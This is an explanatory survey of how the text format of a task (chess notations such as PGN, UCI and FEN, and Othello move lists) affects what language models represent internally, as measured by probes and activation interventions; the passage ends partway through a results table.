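# How the text format of a task shapes what a language model represents internally

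## Text formats, tokens and internal representations

A language model takes in and produces text, so any task for it must first be written as a string of characters, and there is nearly always more than one way to do that. A chess game can be written as a list of moves or as a description of the board, and an addition problem in numerals or in words. Researchers call the rule that turns a situation into text a serialization, or a format. Two formats can describe the same game but lead a model to compute quite different things before it answers. Much of the research on this uses chess because a simple program can check every fact about the board.

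Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits the string into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a model on chess games with a vocabulary of 77 tokens: the 64 squares, six piece letters, four letters for pawn promotions and three special markers. The moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 become six tokens, one per square. General-purpose models use tokenizers built for ordinary text, which split chess notation unevenly. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives an example in which three neighbouring pawns form a single token, a rook and a king form another, and the slash between two rows is combined with the knight after it. Putting spaces between the characters gives every piece its own token.

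Training consists of next-token prediction. At each point in the text the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the loss at that point is

loss = −log p(the token that actually comes next).

The loss is 0.69 when the model assigns the right token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 when it assigns 0.01. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss. The loss formula doesn't refer to boards or rules. If a model trained on lists of moves learns to track the pieces, it does so because tracking them lowers the loss.

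Toshniwal and colleagues give the example of a chess game that begins e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 and continues with the token f1. A white bishop is on f1, and the next token must be the square it moves to. If a model predicts g1, it has probably failed to track the piece type, since bishops do not move sideways. A prediction of g2 probably means that the model has failed to track the white pawn on that square.

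Between the incoming tokens and the prediction lies a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each token starts out as a vector of numbers (768 of them in the small model that Toshniwal and colleagues trained) and each layer adds something to that vector. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as

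h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention step has made its addition. Attention mainly brings in information from other positions, which in a next-token model means earlier ones. The MLP, a small network that works on each position separately, transforms what is already there. Because layers add to the stream, a fact that an early layer works out can remain available to later ones. An "internal representation" of a fact usually means some pattern in these vectors.

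### One position in three notations

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) gives the same chess position in three standard notations. In this position, White has moved a pawn to e4, Black has answered with a pawn to e5, and White has moved a knight to f3.

| Notation | Text | What the text contains | What the reader must work out |
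|---|---|---|---|
| PGN (Portable Game Notation) | `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3` | The kind of piece that moved and its destination | Where the piece came from, and the rest of the board |
| UCI (Universal Chess Interface) | `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3` | The start and end square of each move | Which piece moved, whether it captured anything, and the rest of the board |
| FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation) | `rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2` | Every piece and its square, the side to move, castling rights and move counters | The moves that led here, and which moves are now legal |

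PGN and UCI are move lists, so a reader has to replay the moves to work out the current position. FEN is a state encoding, which describes the position directly.

The two move lists differ more than they seem to. "Nf3" gives a knight and a destination, and the reader has to work out from the position that only the knight on g1 could have moved there. PGN adds the starting file or rank when two pieces of the same kind could legally move to the same square, which depends on the whole board. *PGN-Standard.txt*, the specification that defines the notation, gives an example with white knights on c3 and g1 that both attack e2. Moving the g1 knight there is normally written "Nge2". If a black bishop pins the c3 knight to the white king, the same move is written "Ne2", because only the g1 knight can legally move there. The spelling of a PGN move therefore carries a little information about the position,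 as does a "+" at the end, which marks a check.

UCI has no such variation. *ChessQA* (2025), a benchmark of chess understanding, uses it because the string specifies the move regardless of the board position. However, g1f3 doesn't show that the piece is a knight. Meyer-Kahlen's *UCI (=universal chess interface)* writes castling, in which king and rook move together, as e1g1. This gives only the king's start and end squares, so the reader has to infer the rook's move.

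The FEN string goes through the board row by row from Black's side. Capital letters are white pieces, small letters are black ones, and digits count empty squares. The row "4p3" is four empty squares, a black pawn and three more empty squares, which puts the pawn on e5. "5N2" puts the white knight on f3. After the board come five short fields:

- "b", because it is Black's turn;
- "KQkq", because both players may still castle on either side;
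- a hyphen, because White's last move was not a two-square pawn advance, so there is no square for an en passant capture;
- "1", the number of single moves since the last capture or pawn move;
- "2", the number of the current full move.

No replaying is necessary, although the reader does have to count.

A FEN string records a chess position but not the moves that led to it. For example, the openings 1. Nf3 Nf6 2. Nc3 and 1. Nc3 Nf6 2. Nf3 end in the same string. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) states formally that there is a function from legal move lists to FEN positions. There can be no function in the other direction, because different move lists can produce the same string. The missing history occasionally matters for the rules, because a player can claim a draw when a position has occurred three times. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark in which models must reconstruct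 positions from UCI moves, leaves the record of repeated positions out of its definition of the game state.

The latent state is the set of facts that determine what can happen next but do not appear in the text. For a chess game written as a move list, the latent state is almost the whole board. A FEN string states where every piece is, so its latent state is mostly what follows from the position, such as which pieces are pinned.

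### Probes and interventions

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model trained on UCI moves has the board anywhere in its residual stream. She runs the model on a few thousand games and saves the vector h at one layer and one token position in each. An ordinary chess program replays the games and supplies the right answer to some question, say what stands on f3. There are thirteen possible answers, six white pieces, six black ones and an empty square. She then fits a linear probe,

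ŷ = softmax(W h + b),

adjusting only W and b to make the answers come out right. The model itself stays frozen. The score is the probe's accuracy on games that played no part in fitting it. Sixty-four such probes, one per square, would give the whole board.

Keeping the probe linear helps ensure that its accuracy reflects what the model represents rather than the probe's own computation. The activations contain the moves of the game in some form, so a large enough probe could in principle replay them and work out the board by itself. A linear probe can do little more than read off what the model has already laid out. Its raw score still needs to be compared with a floor, the accuracy that simple features of the input already allow. Barez and colleagues also describe a control in which the researcher fits the same kind of probe to random labels and subtracts that accuracy from the real one.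 According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a low score shows only that a linear probe could not find the property at that particular place in the model.

*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, found that researchers take a probe's high score as a sign of a representation's quality, or of how readable or extractable some piece of information is. But a high score doesn't show that the model uses the information, since later layers may ignore it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this with synthetic tasks and found that probes could recover a property well above chance even when it was random noise with no bearing on the task.

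To test for use, researchers intervene: they edit the activations and watch the output. One kind of edit deletes the direction w along which a probe reads a yes-or-no property,

h̃ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w,

and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. Another overwrites the part of h that the probe reads with the corresponding part from a different input. In chess, a researcher might edit the stream until the probe reports f3 as empty and then look at the predicted moves. If knight moves from f3 lose their probability and the rest of the predictions stay sensible, the model was using what the probe had found. The best-known experiment of this kind used Othello-GPT, a model trained on move lists from the board game Othello.

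Interventions can mislead too. Barez and colleagues point out that deleting a fact may leave traces of it or damage neighbouring information, which makes a drop in performance hard to interpret. Unchanged behaviour is also ambiguous, because the model may store a second copy of the fact elsewhere. A clear change in the predicted direction is much better evidence than no change.

### What a change of format alters

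Switching from PGN to FEN looks like one change. It is really three, and they can have separate effects on what a model represents.

Switching between move lists and FEN strings changes the information available in the input. A move list contains more information, because anyone who knows the rules can compute the position from the moves but not the moves from the position. In practice, a FEN string is easier to use because it gives the location of each piece directly. The amount of information and its ease of use both matter, and one can change without the other. Lesort and colleagues gave their models a FEN string and a list of every legal move. The list added no fact that the rules did not already imply, but the models no longer had to work out the legal moves themselves.

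The tokens that the model must predict also change. In ordinary next-token training every token of the text is a target as well as an input, so a model trained on FEN strings has to produce boards, while a model trained on moves never does. Even between move notations the targets differ in how much each one settles at once. If "Nf3" is a single token, the model must choose the piece and the destination in one step. UCI with one token per square splits the choice in two:

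p(g1f3) = p(g1) × p(f3 | g1).

When the model predicts f3, the starting square is already in its input. Toshniwal and colleagues also inserted the piece letter before some moves during training (N, g1, f3), then left the letters out of the game record at test time. They expected the letters to help the model track pieces by providing extra supervision. But each letter is also extra input for the tokens that follow it, so any benefit could come from the supervision or from the added input.

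Then there are the names of the symbols. Swap every "e4" for "k9", and every other square for some other arbitrary label, and the games remain the same games. For a model trained from scratch with one token per square this should make no difference, because the vector for each token starts out random anyway. A model pretrained on internet text is another matter, since it has met "e4" in countless discussions of chess. Names also matter when the tokenizer splits squares into characters. The shared "e" in e4 and e5 then shows that the two squares lie on the same file, and an arbitrary relabelling would destroy that hint. (Numbers raise a similar problem, with digits in place of files and ranks.)

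An experiment that compares PGN with FEN changes all of these together, so any difference it finds could have several causes. Better designs hold some of them fixed. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six commercial models to evaluate the same positions from a FEN string and from an English description generated from it by a template. The description contained everything in the FEN, and both answers had to be scores in hundredths of a pawn. Across this test and three others that altered positions in controlled ways, gaps of more than three pawns between paired evaluations were common for every model. The wording alone can therefore change the output substantially. But these tests measured only outputs, so they don't show whether the models represented the two versions differently or represented them alike and went wrong later.

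### World models

People use "world model" for anything from a simulator to a vague notion of common sense. In the literature on formats and representations it has a narrower meaning: an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the latent state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, make this precise. Let W be the world, α the process that turns the world into input data, and f₁ the part of the network up to some intermediate layer. That layer contains a world model M if there is a simple function g, for instance a linear probe, such that

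g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

for every state w of the world, at least to a good approximation. Here φ is the simplified description of the world that interests the researcher. In chess, w is a game in progress and φ(w) is the board. The equation then means that reading the board out of the network gives the same answer as looking at the board.

The definition does not require the network to simulate the effects of actions, but good performance alone does not satisfy it. Li and colleagues note that a lookup table could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly, and hardly anyone would say it had a model of the game.

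In a chess experiment α is the format, and Li and colleagues add conditions that depend heavily on it. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read M straight from the input. A FEN string comes close to failing this condition because it is designed to spell out the board. They call a world model "emergent" only if M is not already in the output, which rules out a model trained to write FEN strings. They call it "causal" if it determines some aspect of the network's output. Their example is a network that an earlier team trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when the team fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

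Overseers of AI systems would like to read more important facts from a model's internal representations than the position of a chess knight, such as which goal an agent is pursuing or whether it has classified its situation as a test. If the format of the training data affects which facts a model represents, and how plainly, developers might be able to choose formats that make the safety-relevant facts easier to read.

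## What theory says a format makes a model compute

A program can convert a PGN record into a UCI record and back without loss, and either record determines the board position, as a FEN string does. All three texts therefore carry the same amount of information about the position by the standard measure, Shannon's mutual information. That measure is of limited use here because it puts no limit on the reader's computation, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

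### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the reader explicitly. They fix a set V of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and define

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f\[x\](y)],

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that a predictor in V, the set of permitted predictors, can reach when it predicts Y from X. The usable information I_V, also called predictive V-information, is the amount by which X can reduce that loss. It equals H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X), where ∅ stands for no input. If V contains every function, I_V is Shannon's mutual information.

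Their main example is encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same Shannon information about any topic label, because unlimited computation can turn one into the other. But an ordinary text classifier can't use the encrypted version. Decrypting the message therefore creates usable information, whereas under the data processing inequality, no computation on the message can increase its mutual information with the label.

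A smaller example is closer to chess. Suppose a log records, for each of ten minutes, whether someone flipped a lamp's switch, with a probability of one half each time. The lamp started off, so it is now on if the number of flips is odd. The log determines the lamp's state, so it carries one full bit of information about it. Yet the best logistic classifier on the ten entries always assigns a probability of one half, so the information usable by this kind of classifier is zero. If the word "on" or "off" replaces the log, the same kind of classifier can use the whole bit.

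A move list is a log of this sort, and a FEN string is closer to the word "on". But FEN uses digits to count empty squares, so the character that describes f3 moves around in the string from one board position to another. A linear classifier on the raw characters would struggle with that too. Writing one character for every square removes the problem.

A linear probe also measures usable information, where X is the model's activations and V is the set of linear classifiers. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can hold a lot of information about a fact but offer little usable information if the fact is encoded in a highly nonlinear form.

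Comparing probe scores between formats needs more care than this suggests. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to rescale each score as

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the full input. In one of Garg's tests, on transformers that pool the results of simulated studies, a change in the data lowered the raw probe score from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of the gap that the probe recovered hardly moved (0.78 before, 0.82 after). The data had become less informative, and the representation was as good as before. With FEN the trouble is at the other end. The text gives away the location of every piece, so the floor almost touches the ceiling, and a high score for piece locations is no evidence that the model computed anything.

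### Replaying the moves

Junkin and Nathanson, in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, turn the difference between the formats into a claim about what a model must learn. Let G be the function that replays a move list into a position. A model trained on PGN has to learn

moves → (G) → position → next move,

while a model trained on FEN learns only the last arrow. They reason that pieces threaten and protect each other according to where they stand, so a model that receives moves must reconstruct some version of the board before it can choose well.

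A transformer can compute G in fewer layers by handling the squares in parallel than by updating the board one move at a time. What layer 5 computes at one token is available to later tokens only from layer 6 upward, so move-by-move updating takes at least one layer per move, and a game of forty moves a side would need at least eighty. To find out what is on f3 without replaying the game, the model can look for the last move that involved f3. In UCI, that move is enough to determine whether the square is occupied (castling and en passant aside), but to identify the piece the model has to trace it back from square to square. In PGN, the notation for the last move to f3 includes the piece's name, but it is harder to determine whether that piece has since left, because PGN usually omits the starting square.

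*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that tracking a chessboard from UCI moves is NC¹-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. Complexity theorists generally expect that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve such problems exactly at every input length. The proof encodes arbitrary rearrangements of five objects as moves on a specially constructed board, so it concerns the worst case and doesn't rule out a modest network replaying ordinary games of ordinary length without error.

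Junkin and Nathanson rightly call their argument an intuition and not a formal proof. They never define the "representational complexity" that is supposed to be greater for PGN. More importantly, a function that can be written as two steps need not be computed in two steps, and the combination may be simpler than its parts. For example, when Black has just captured on e5, recapturing there is often the best reply. The last move in the PGN gives that square, while a FEN string does not show which piece has just captured.

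The two models also have slightly different targets. A FEN string leaves out repeated positions, so a model trained on FEN can at most learn the best policy for a player who has forgotten the game so far. In the experiments, the models trained on FEN still found the chess engine's preferred move more often, but the models being compared also differed in their data and attention mask.

### Harder text can teach more

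The arguments so far favour the state encoding because it makes more information usable and leaves the model less to compute. But a format that makes a task easy may also lead the model to learn less. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that usable information measures only how unpredictable the data remain for the best permitted model, not how much structure that model contains. They look for the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within a fixed compute budget, and split that description into two parts. The length of the part that specifies the model is the epiplexity. The length of the rest is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the randomness that remains for an observer with that budget. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the training loss curve and its final value.

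Their chess experiment is a direct test of format. They trained transformers on games from the website Lichess, written either as the moves followed by the final position in FEN or as the final position followed by the moves. For Shannon the order can't matter, since

H(moves) + H(board | moves) = H(board) + H(moves | board).

For a bounded learner, it matters whether a chess game's moves or its board come first in the text. A model given the moves can replay them to get the board, but a model given the board has to infer how the game could have reached it. The board-first order gave higher loss and higher epiplexity, except at small compute budgets, where the difference vanished. Finzi and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on two new tasks. The models did about equally well on chess puzzles, but the board-first model was clearly more accurate at evaluating positions.

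They conclude that the harder order forces a model to develop richer representations of the board. That is plausible, but they didn't probe the models for it, and the transfer result has a simpler explanation. The evaluation task supplies positions in FEN. The board-first model was trained to predict the accompanying moves from FEN strings, while the moves-first model was only trained to produce those strings at the end of a game.

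### Renaming the tokens

Changing only the names of the tokens is the one case in which theory gives an exact answer. Take a model with input embeddings E and output weights U, one row per token in each, and let π be any permutation of the vocabulary. Define a renamed model Φ(θ) by moving the rows,

E′[π(a)] = E[a] and U′[π(a)] = U[a] for every token a,

and leaving all other weights alone. The argument then takes four steps.

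1. The renamed model treats renamed text exactly as the original treats the original text: p_Φ(θ)(π(next) | π(context)) = p_θ(next | context). Each token still fetches the same vector, and nothing in the layers above depends on a token's identity in any other way. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, states this as a lemma for language models.
2. The losses are therefore equal. Since Φ only reorders the parameters, the gradients are equal up to the same reordering.
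3. A training step preserves the match. This includes steps of Adam, the usual optimizer, because it scales each parameter by that parameter's own history. By induction the two runs stay matched to the end.
4. If the initial weights are independent random draws from one distribution, Φ(θ₀) is exactly as likely a starting point as θ₀.

Training from scratch on renamed text therefore gives the same distribution of outcomes as training on the original, apart from the moved rows. Moving these rows does not change the vectors in the residual stream, so the distribution of probe scores is also the same. Two runs with the same random seed will still differ, so an experiment needs several seeds. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) used the same reasoning for simple networks, including ones trained with Adam. *Induction Heads Interpolate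 N-Grams* (2026) proves the corresponding property of the gradient for a simplified transformer.

This symmetry makes learning harder. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) studied networks that learn to add numbers modulo p, with an arbitrary symbol for each number, so that nothing about the symbols marks 6 and 7 as neighbours. They prove that early in training, while a network still behaves like a method with a fixed measure of similarity between examples, it cannot generalize unless it has seen a constant fraction of all possible sums. Networks later leave this regime, and they show that suitably regularized ones can generalize from a share of the p² sums that shrinks as p grows. Similarly, a chess model with one token per square can learn that e4 borders e5 only from the games.

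The argument breaks down in some common situations. A pretrained model does not start from random embeddings, so step 4 fails. In a mixed corpus, renaming the squares in the game records but not in the surrounding commentary is not a permutation of the whole text. The records and commentary no longer share names for the squares, so the model may lose the ability to apply what it learns from one to the other. The MetaOthello experiments examine renaming in the board game Othello.

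The remaining problem is the tokenizer. Renaming must map single tokens to single tokens, but a change of spelling can move token boundaries. For example, swapping "e4" for "k9" may turn one token into two. If every character is a token, replacing the letter e with k throughout is harmless because it only permutes the tokens, but giving whole squares arbitrary new names is not a permutation. Merged tokens can also hurt training. Junkin and Nathanson report that two pretrained models failed to converge on FEN until they replaced the default tokenizers, which fused neighbouring pieces such as "pk" into one token.

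### Facts that do not help the next prediction

Suppose White has just moved and the model must predict the first square of Black's reply. White's pawn on a2 usually doesn't affect which replies are legal. Why would the model represent that pawn at this point if the loss measures only next-token prediction?

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why a model computes information useful for later tokens in advance. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes features that are irrelevant to the current prediction because they help with later ones. Training can produce this because later positions attend to earlier ones, so the loss at a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier positions. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that help with the current prediction also happen to help with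 later ones.

To separate them, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models, in which the loss at one position cannot adjust the computation at earlier positions. They first built a task where preparing in advance helps. With probability p, the target is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous inputs; otherwise it is the current input. A two-layer transformer can do this if it computes each sine in advance and adds them up later. With p = 0.3, the normal model reached a loss of 0.003 and the myopic one 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. Linear probes found the sine at the position of its own input, where it was not yet useful.

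The difference between normal and myopic training was much smaller on ordinary text. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier tokens. In a second series of models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size.

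Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third source. They call a feature useless for next-token prediction if some optimal predictor of the next token does without it, and they split the training gradient into three exhaustive parts:

- direct learning, from the loss on the next token;
- pre-caching, from losses at later positions that attend to this one;
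- circuit sharing, from everything else. The same weights run at every position, so a circuit that pays off at one token also runs at tokens where it is of no use.

The white pawn on a2 matters again when White is to move. The model's later predictions may use what it stored about the pawn during Black's turn, and the circuit that locates white pawns before White's moves will also run before Black's.

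Rofin and colleagues tested this on a transformer trained on random Othello games. Probes decoded squares more accurately when those squares affected the next legal moves, and the difference grew with depth. The researchers then retrained the model and measured how far each part of the gradient pushed it towards its final features. For squares that did not affect the next legal moves, the 95% interval for direct learning included zero (−4.7 to 2.7), while those for pre-caching (preparation for later moves; 0.6 to 3.1) and circuit sharing (2.9 to 9.9) were positive. The model therefore learns these squares too, but less well, and circuit sharing seems to contribute more than pre-caching.

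The evidence for natural language is mixed. On simple children's stories, Rofin and colleagues measured a loss of 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap is far larger than in the GPT-2 experiment, though the data were different and the models much smaller. Probes for grammatical features did equally well on the normal and myopic models. In Google's Gemma 2, features that had unusually high or low influence on later predictions, compared with their influence on the next one, were more often about code and other formal text. But the features most useful for guessing tokens several steps ahead tended not to be the pre-cached ones, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation of look-ahead.

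The format therefore determines which token depends on which fact, and how soon that token comes. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on strings from a formal grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to write out paths through a graph held much more information about distant ones. It also matters which tokens count towards the loss. Junkin and Nathanson trained their Llama model on prompts that contained a FEN string, but counted only the tokens of the best move towards the loss. Direct learning therefore had no effect at the board tokens, and whatever the model computed there came from the other two sources.

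### Independent facts in separate subspaces

The theory so far concerns which facts a model represents, while Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, study how a model arranges them. They generated text from five hidden processes running side by side. At each step, three processes emit one of three symbols and two emit one of four, which gives 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations. Each combination got its own token, and a start marker brought the vocabulary to 433. The tokens were assigned arbitrarily, so nothing in a token shows that it stands for five symbols.

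To predict well, a model must track what the text so far implies about each of the five processes, using a three-component state for each. A joint representation of all five takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. If the processes are independent given the observed tokens, the model can track them separately without losing anything, which takes only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the residual stream, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. Each process had its own subspace of about two dimensions, nearly orthogonal to the others. The main model was 120 dimensions wide, too narrow for a joint representation, but Shai and colleagues got similar results with a width of 480. The processes were already separated in the token embeddings.

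They also replaced some tokens at random, which makes the separate representation lossy. The models' representations still collapsed to about ten dimensions early in training and expanded only later, when the noise was strong enough. Transformers apparently tend to learn separate subspaces even when this makes them somewhat less accurate.

Chess does not satisfy the independence condition, since whether a rook can move depends on its neighbours. But a complete move list determines what is on every square, so a model can represent each square in a separate subspace without losing information. That takes 64 × 12 = 768 dimensions, instead of one for nearly every possible position. Whether separate subspaces suffice therefore depends partly on what the format leaves out. If a version of PGN never added the starting file, and White played "Ne2" with unpinned knights on c3 and g1, the move would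 not show which knight had moved. Exactly one of those two squares would now be empty, and a model that tracked them separately would lose that connection.

### Predictions

These arguments make several predictions that experiments can check.

- In a model trained on move lists, linear probes should find the board well above the floor, but only after some layers of computation. In a model that reads FEN, piece locations should be available almost immediately. Pins and attacked squares, which neither text spells out, are better facts for comparing the two.
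- A model that receives the board should choose better moves than an equally large one that receives the moves. If replaying is the reason, its lead should grow with the length of the game and shrink as the other model gets more layers. *Chess-World-Model* isolates the replaying, because its models never have to choose a move.
- Renaming tokens one for one should make no difference to a model trained from scratch on a single format, beyond the variation between random seeds. It can matter for pretrained models and mixed corpora.
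- Facts that bear on the next token should be easier to read than facts that matter only later. Changing the format so that some token depends directly on a fact should make that fact more legible.
- Facts that vary independently, given the text, should occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces, whatever the tokens look like.

The theories disagree about which format is better. Usable information and the composition argument favour the format that leaves the model the least to compute, while the epiplexity results suggest that a model learns more from a format that requires more computation. A fair test would train one model on each format, then compare them on a task whose format is equally unfamiliar to both.

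## Probing models trained only on move lists

If a model trained on move lists has to reconstruct the position, it should be possible to read the board from its activations. Researchers first did this with a model trained on Othello, a game on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Black and White take turns placing discs of their own colour. Each new disc must enclose at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the enclosed discs flip to that colour. A player with no such move passes.

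In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) wrote each Othello game as a list of the squares where the players placed discs. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. No token shows a disc's colour, whose turn it is, which discs flip or whether a player has passed.

Othello-GPT has eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. The researchers trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. The version trained on random games ranked an illegal move first in only 0.01% of positions, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, they trained a third version without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on unseen games was still 0.02%.

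### Reading the board from Othello-GPT

It is easy to work out from a list of Othello moves which squares are occupied. Discs never leave the board, so a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when its token has appeared. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the first layer's attention step already does this lookup. Directly after that step, a linear probe separated empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. Colour is harder to work out because a disc can flip several times after it is placed, and no token records the flips.

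Li and colleagues fitted probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% in every layer, compared with about 27% on an untrained network, so training had apparently added little. Nonlinear probes, which were small networks with one hidden layer, reached an error rate of 1.7% after layer 7, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear way.

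They also showed that the model uses this board. They adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe decoded a different state for one square, then compared the model's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edited model made 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce (0.06 errors against 2.59), which never occur in training, so the model can't have memorized the right moves for them.

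Nanda and colleagues kept the same model but relabelled each square as holding a disc of the player to move ("mine"), a disc of the opponent ("yours") or nothing. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75% for black, white and empty. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello-GPT and got almost the same figures, 99.5% and 76%. So Othello-GPT does represent the board linearly. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc just by adding one vector to the residual stream at each layer, and the edited model then made 0.10 errors per position.

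A model does not always use the board state that a probe can read from its activations. Hazineh and colleagues also trained one-layer models, which predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes read the board from that layer about as well as from the first layer of the eight-layer model, where their accuracy was 91%. Yet editing this representation of the board hardly changed the one-layer model's predictions. In the eight-layer model, edits worked in the middle layers but failed in the last two, apparently because the model had already used the board by then. The probes were close to their most accurate in those last two layers.

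Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, and more often towards the end, the model computed the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a rough rule may be enough to predict the legal moves. Editing the model's representation of the board still worked in this phase (0.11 errors against 1.99), which suggests that the model combines a rough rule with the full board.

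### Why the model represents "mine" and "yours"

Hazineh and colleagues explain the result by pointing out that the rules of Othello treat both players alike. For either player, a legal move is an empty square at one end of a line of the opponent's discs, with one of the player's own discs at the other end. A network that stores discs as "mine" and "yours" can therefore use one circuit for every position, while one that stored them as black and white would need two circuits or a switch that depends on the turn.

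The labels "mine" and "yours" swap at every token, because a disc that is "mine" before one player's move is "yours" before the opponent's. This would be awkward for a program that keeps one board and updates it, but a transformer computes the board anew at each token, so the swapping adds little difficulty.

The move list does not mark whose turn it is, but the model can work it out by counting because turns alternate. The opponent's moves are zero, two, four and so on tokens back from the latest token, and those of the player about to move are one, three, five and so on. Both Nanda and colleagues and Hazineh and colleagues found attention heads (the parallel units within an attention step) that attend only to every other move. In the game that Hazineh and colleagues examined, nearly all heads in layers 3 and 4 were of this kind. Labelling moves as mine and yours, rather than as Black's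 and White's, has an advantage when the network applies the rules. It does not make counting easier, since a head could just as well pick out all odd positions in the list, which are Black's moves.

When an Othello player has no legal move and must pass, the other player moves twice in a row, but the move list doesn't record the pass. The model has to infer it from the first player's lack of legal moves. When Garg tested the original Othello-GPT on 1,000 new random games, the model predicted a legal move in 99.94% of positions overall but in 98.67% of those after a pass.

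The coordinates also explain why the two kinds of probe disagreed. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc belongs to the player to move when

m = c × p

is +1. Multiplying by p again gives c = m × p, so the colour is a product of two things that the model represents separately. A linear probe can't compute a product, just as it could not tell from the log of switch flips whether the lamp was on. A small nonlinear network can.

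This also explains the 75% score. About 47% of the squares in these games are empty, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would score 0.47 + 0.53/2, or about 74%.

The linear directions themselves have some structure. A set of separate probes needs 64 × 3 = 192 directions, one for each combination of square and state. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, instead fitted one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state, and scored each combination as

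score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c,

where the matrix B is a linear function of the activations. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, this probe reached 99% accuracy with fewer parameters than the separate probes. The directions for "mine on C4" and "yours on C4" therefore share a component for the square.

The fitted square vectors also follow the rows and columns of the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar grid in the directions of the original linear probes, with neighbouring squares next to each other in a two-dimensional projection. The tokens don't encode this layout, so the model must have learned it from the games. However, Li and colleagues saw a jumbled version of the grid even in probes on an untrained network, so part of it comes from correlations between neighbouring squares in the data. The grid also means that the subspaces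 for neighbouring squares are not fully separate, as they would be if the squares varied independently.

### What the moves already give away

Li and colleagues used an untrained network for comparison, which mixes its inputs at random. A probe on it therefore gives some idea of how much of the board can be recovered without any learned computation. A better baseline would probe the moves themselves, encoded in the most helpful form that still leaves out the computation being tested for.

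In Othello, that computation is flipping discs. Garg built three sets of features from the move list, none of which accounts for flips, and fitted linear and nonlinear classifiers to each set. The best classifier's accuracy is the floor, and the ceiling is 1 because the moves determine the board. The table gives each probe's gain over the floor as a share of the gap between floor and ceiling.

| Features available to the floor | Floor | Linear probe, black/white (accuracy 0.74) | Nonlinear probe, black/white (0.89) | Linear probe, mine/yours (0.99) |
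|---|---|---|---|---|
| The square and the move number | 0.62 | 33% | 72% | 96% |
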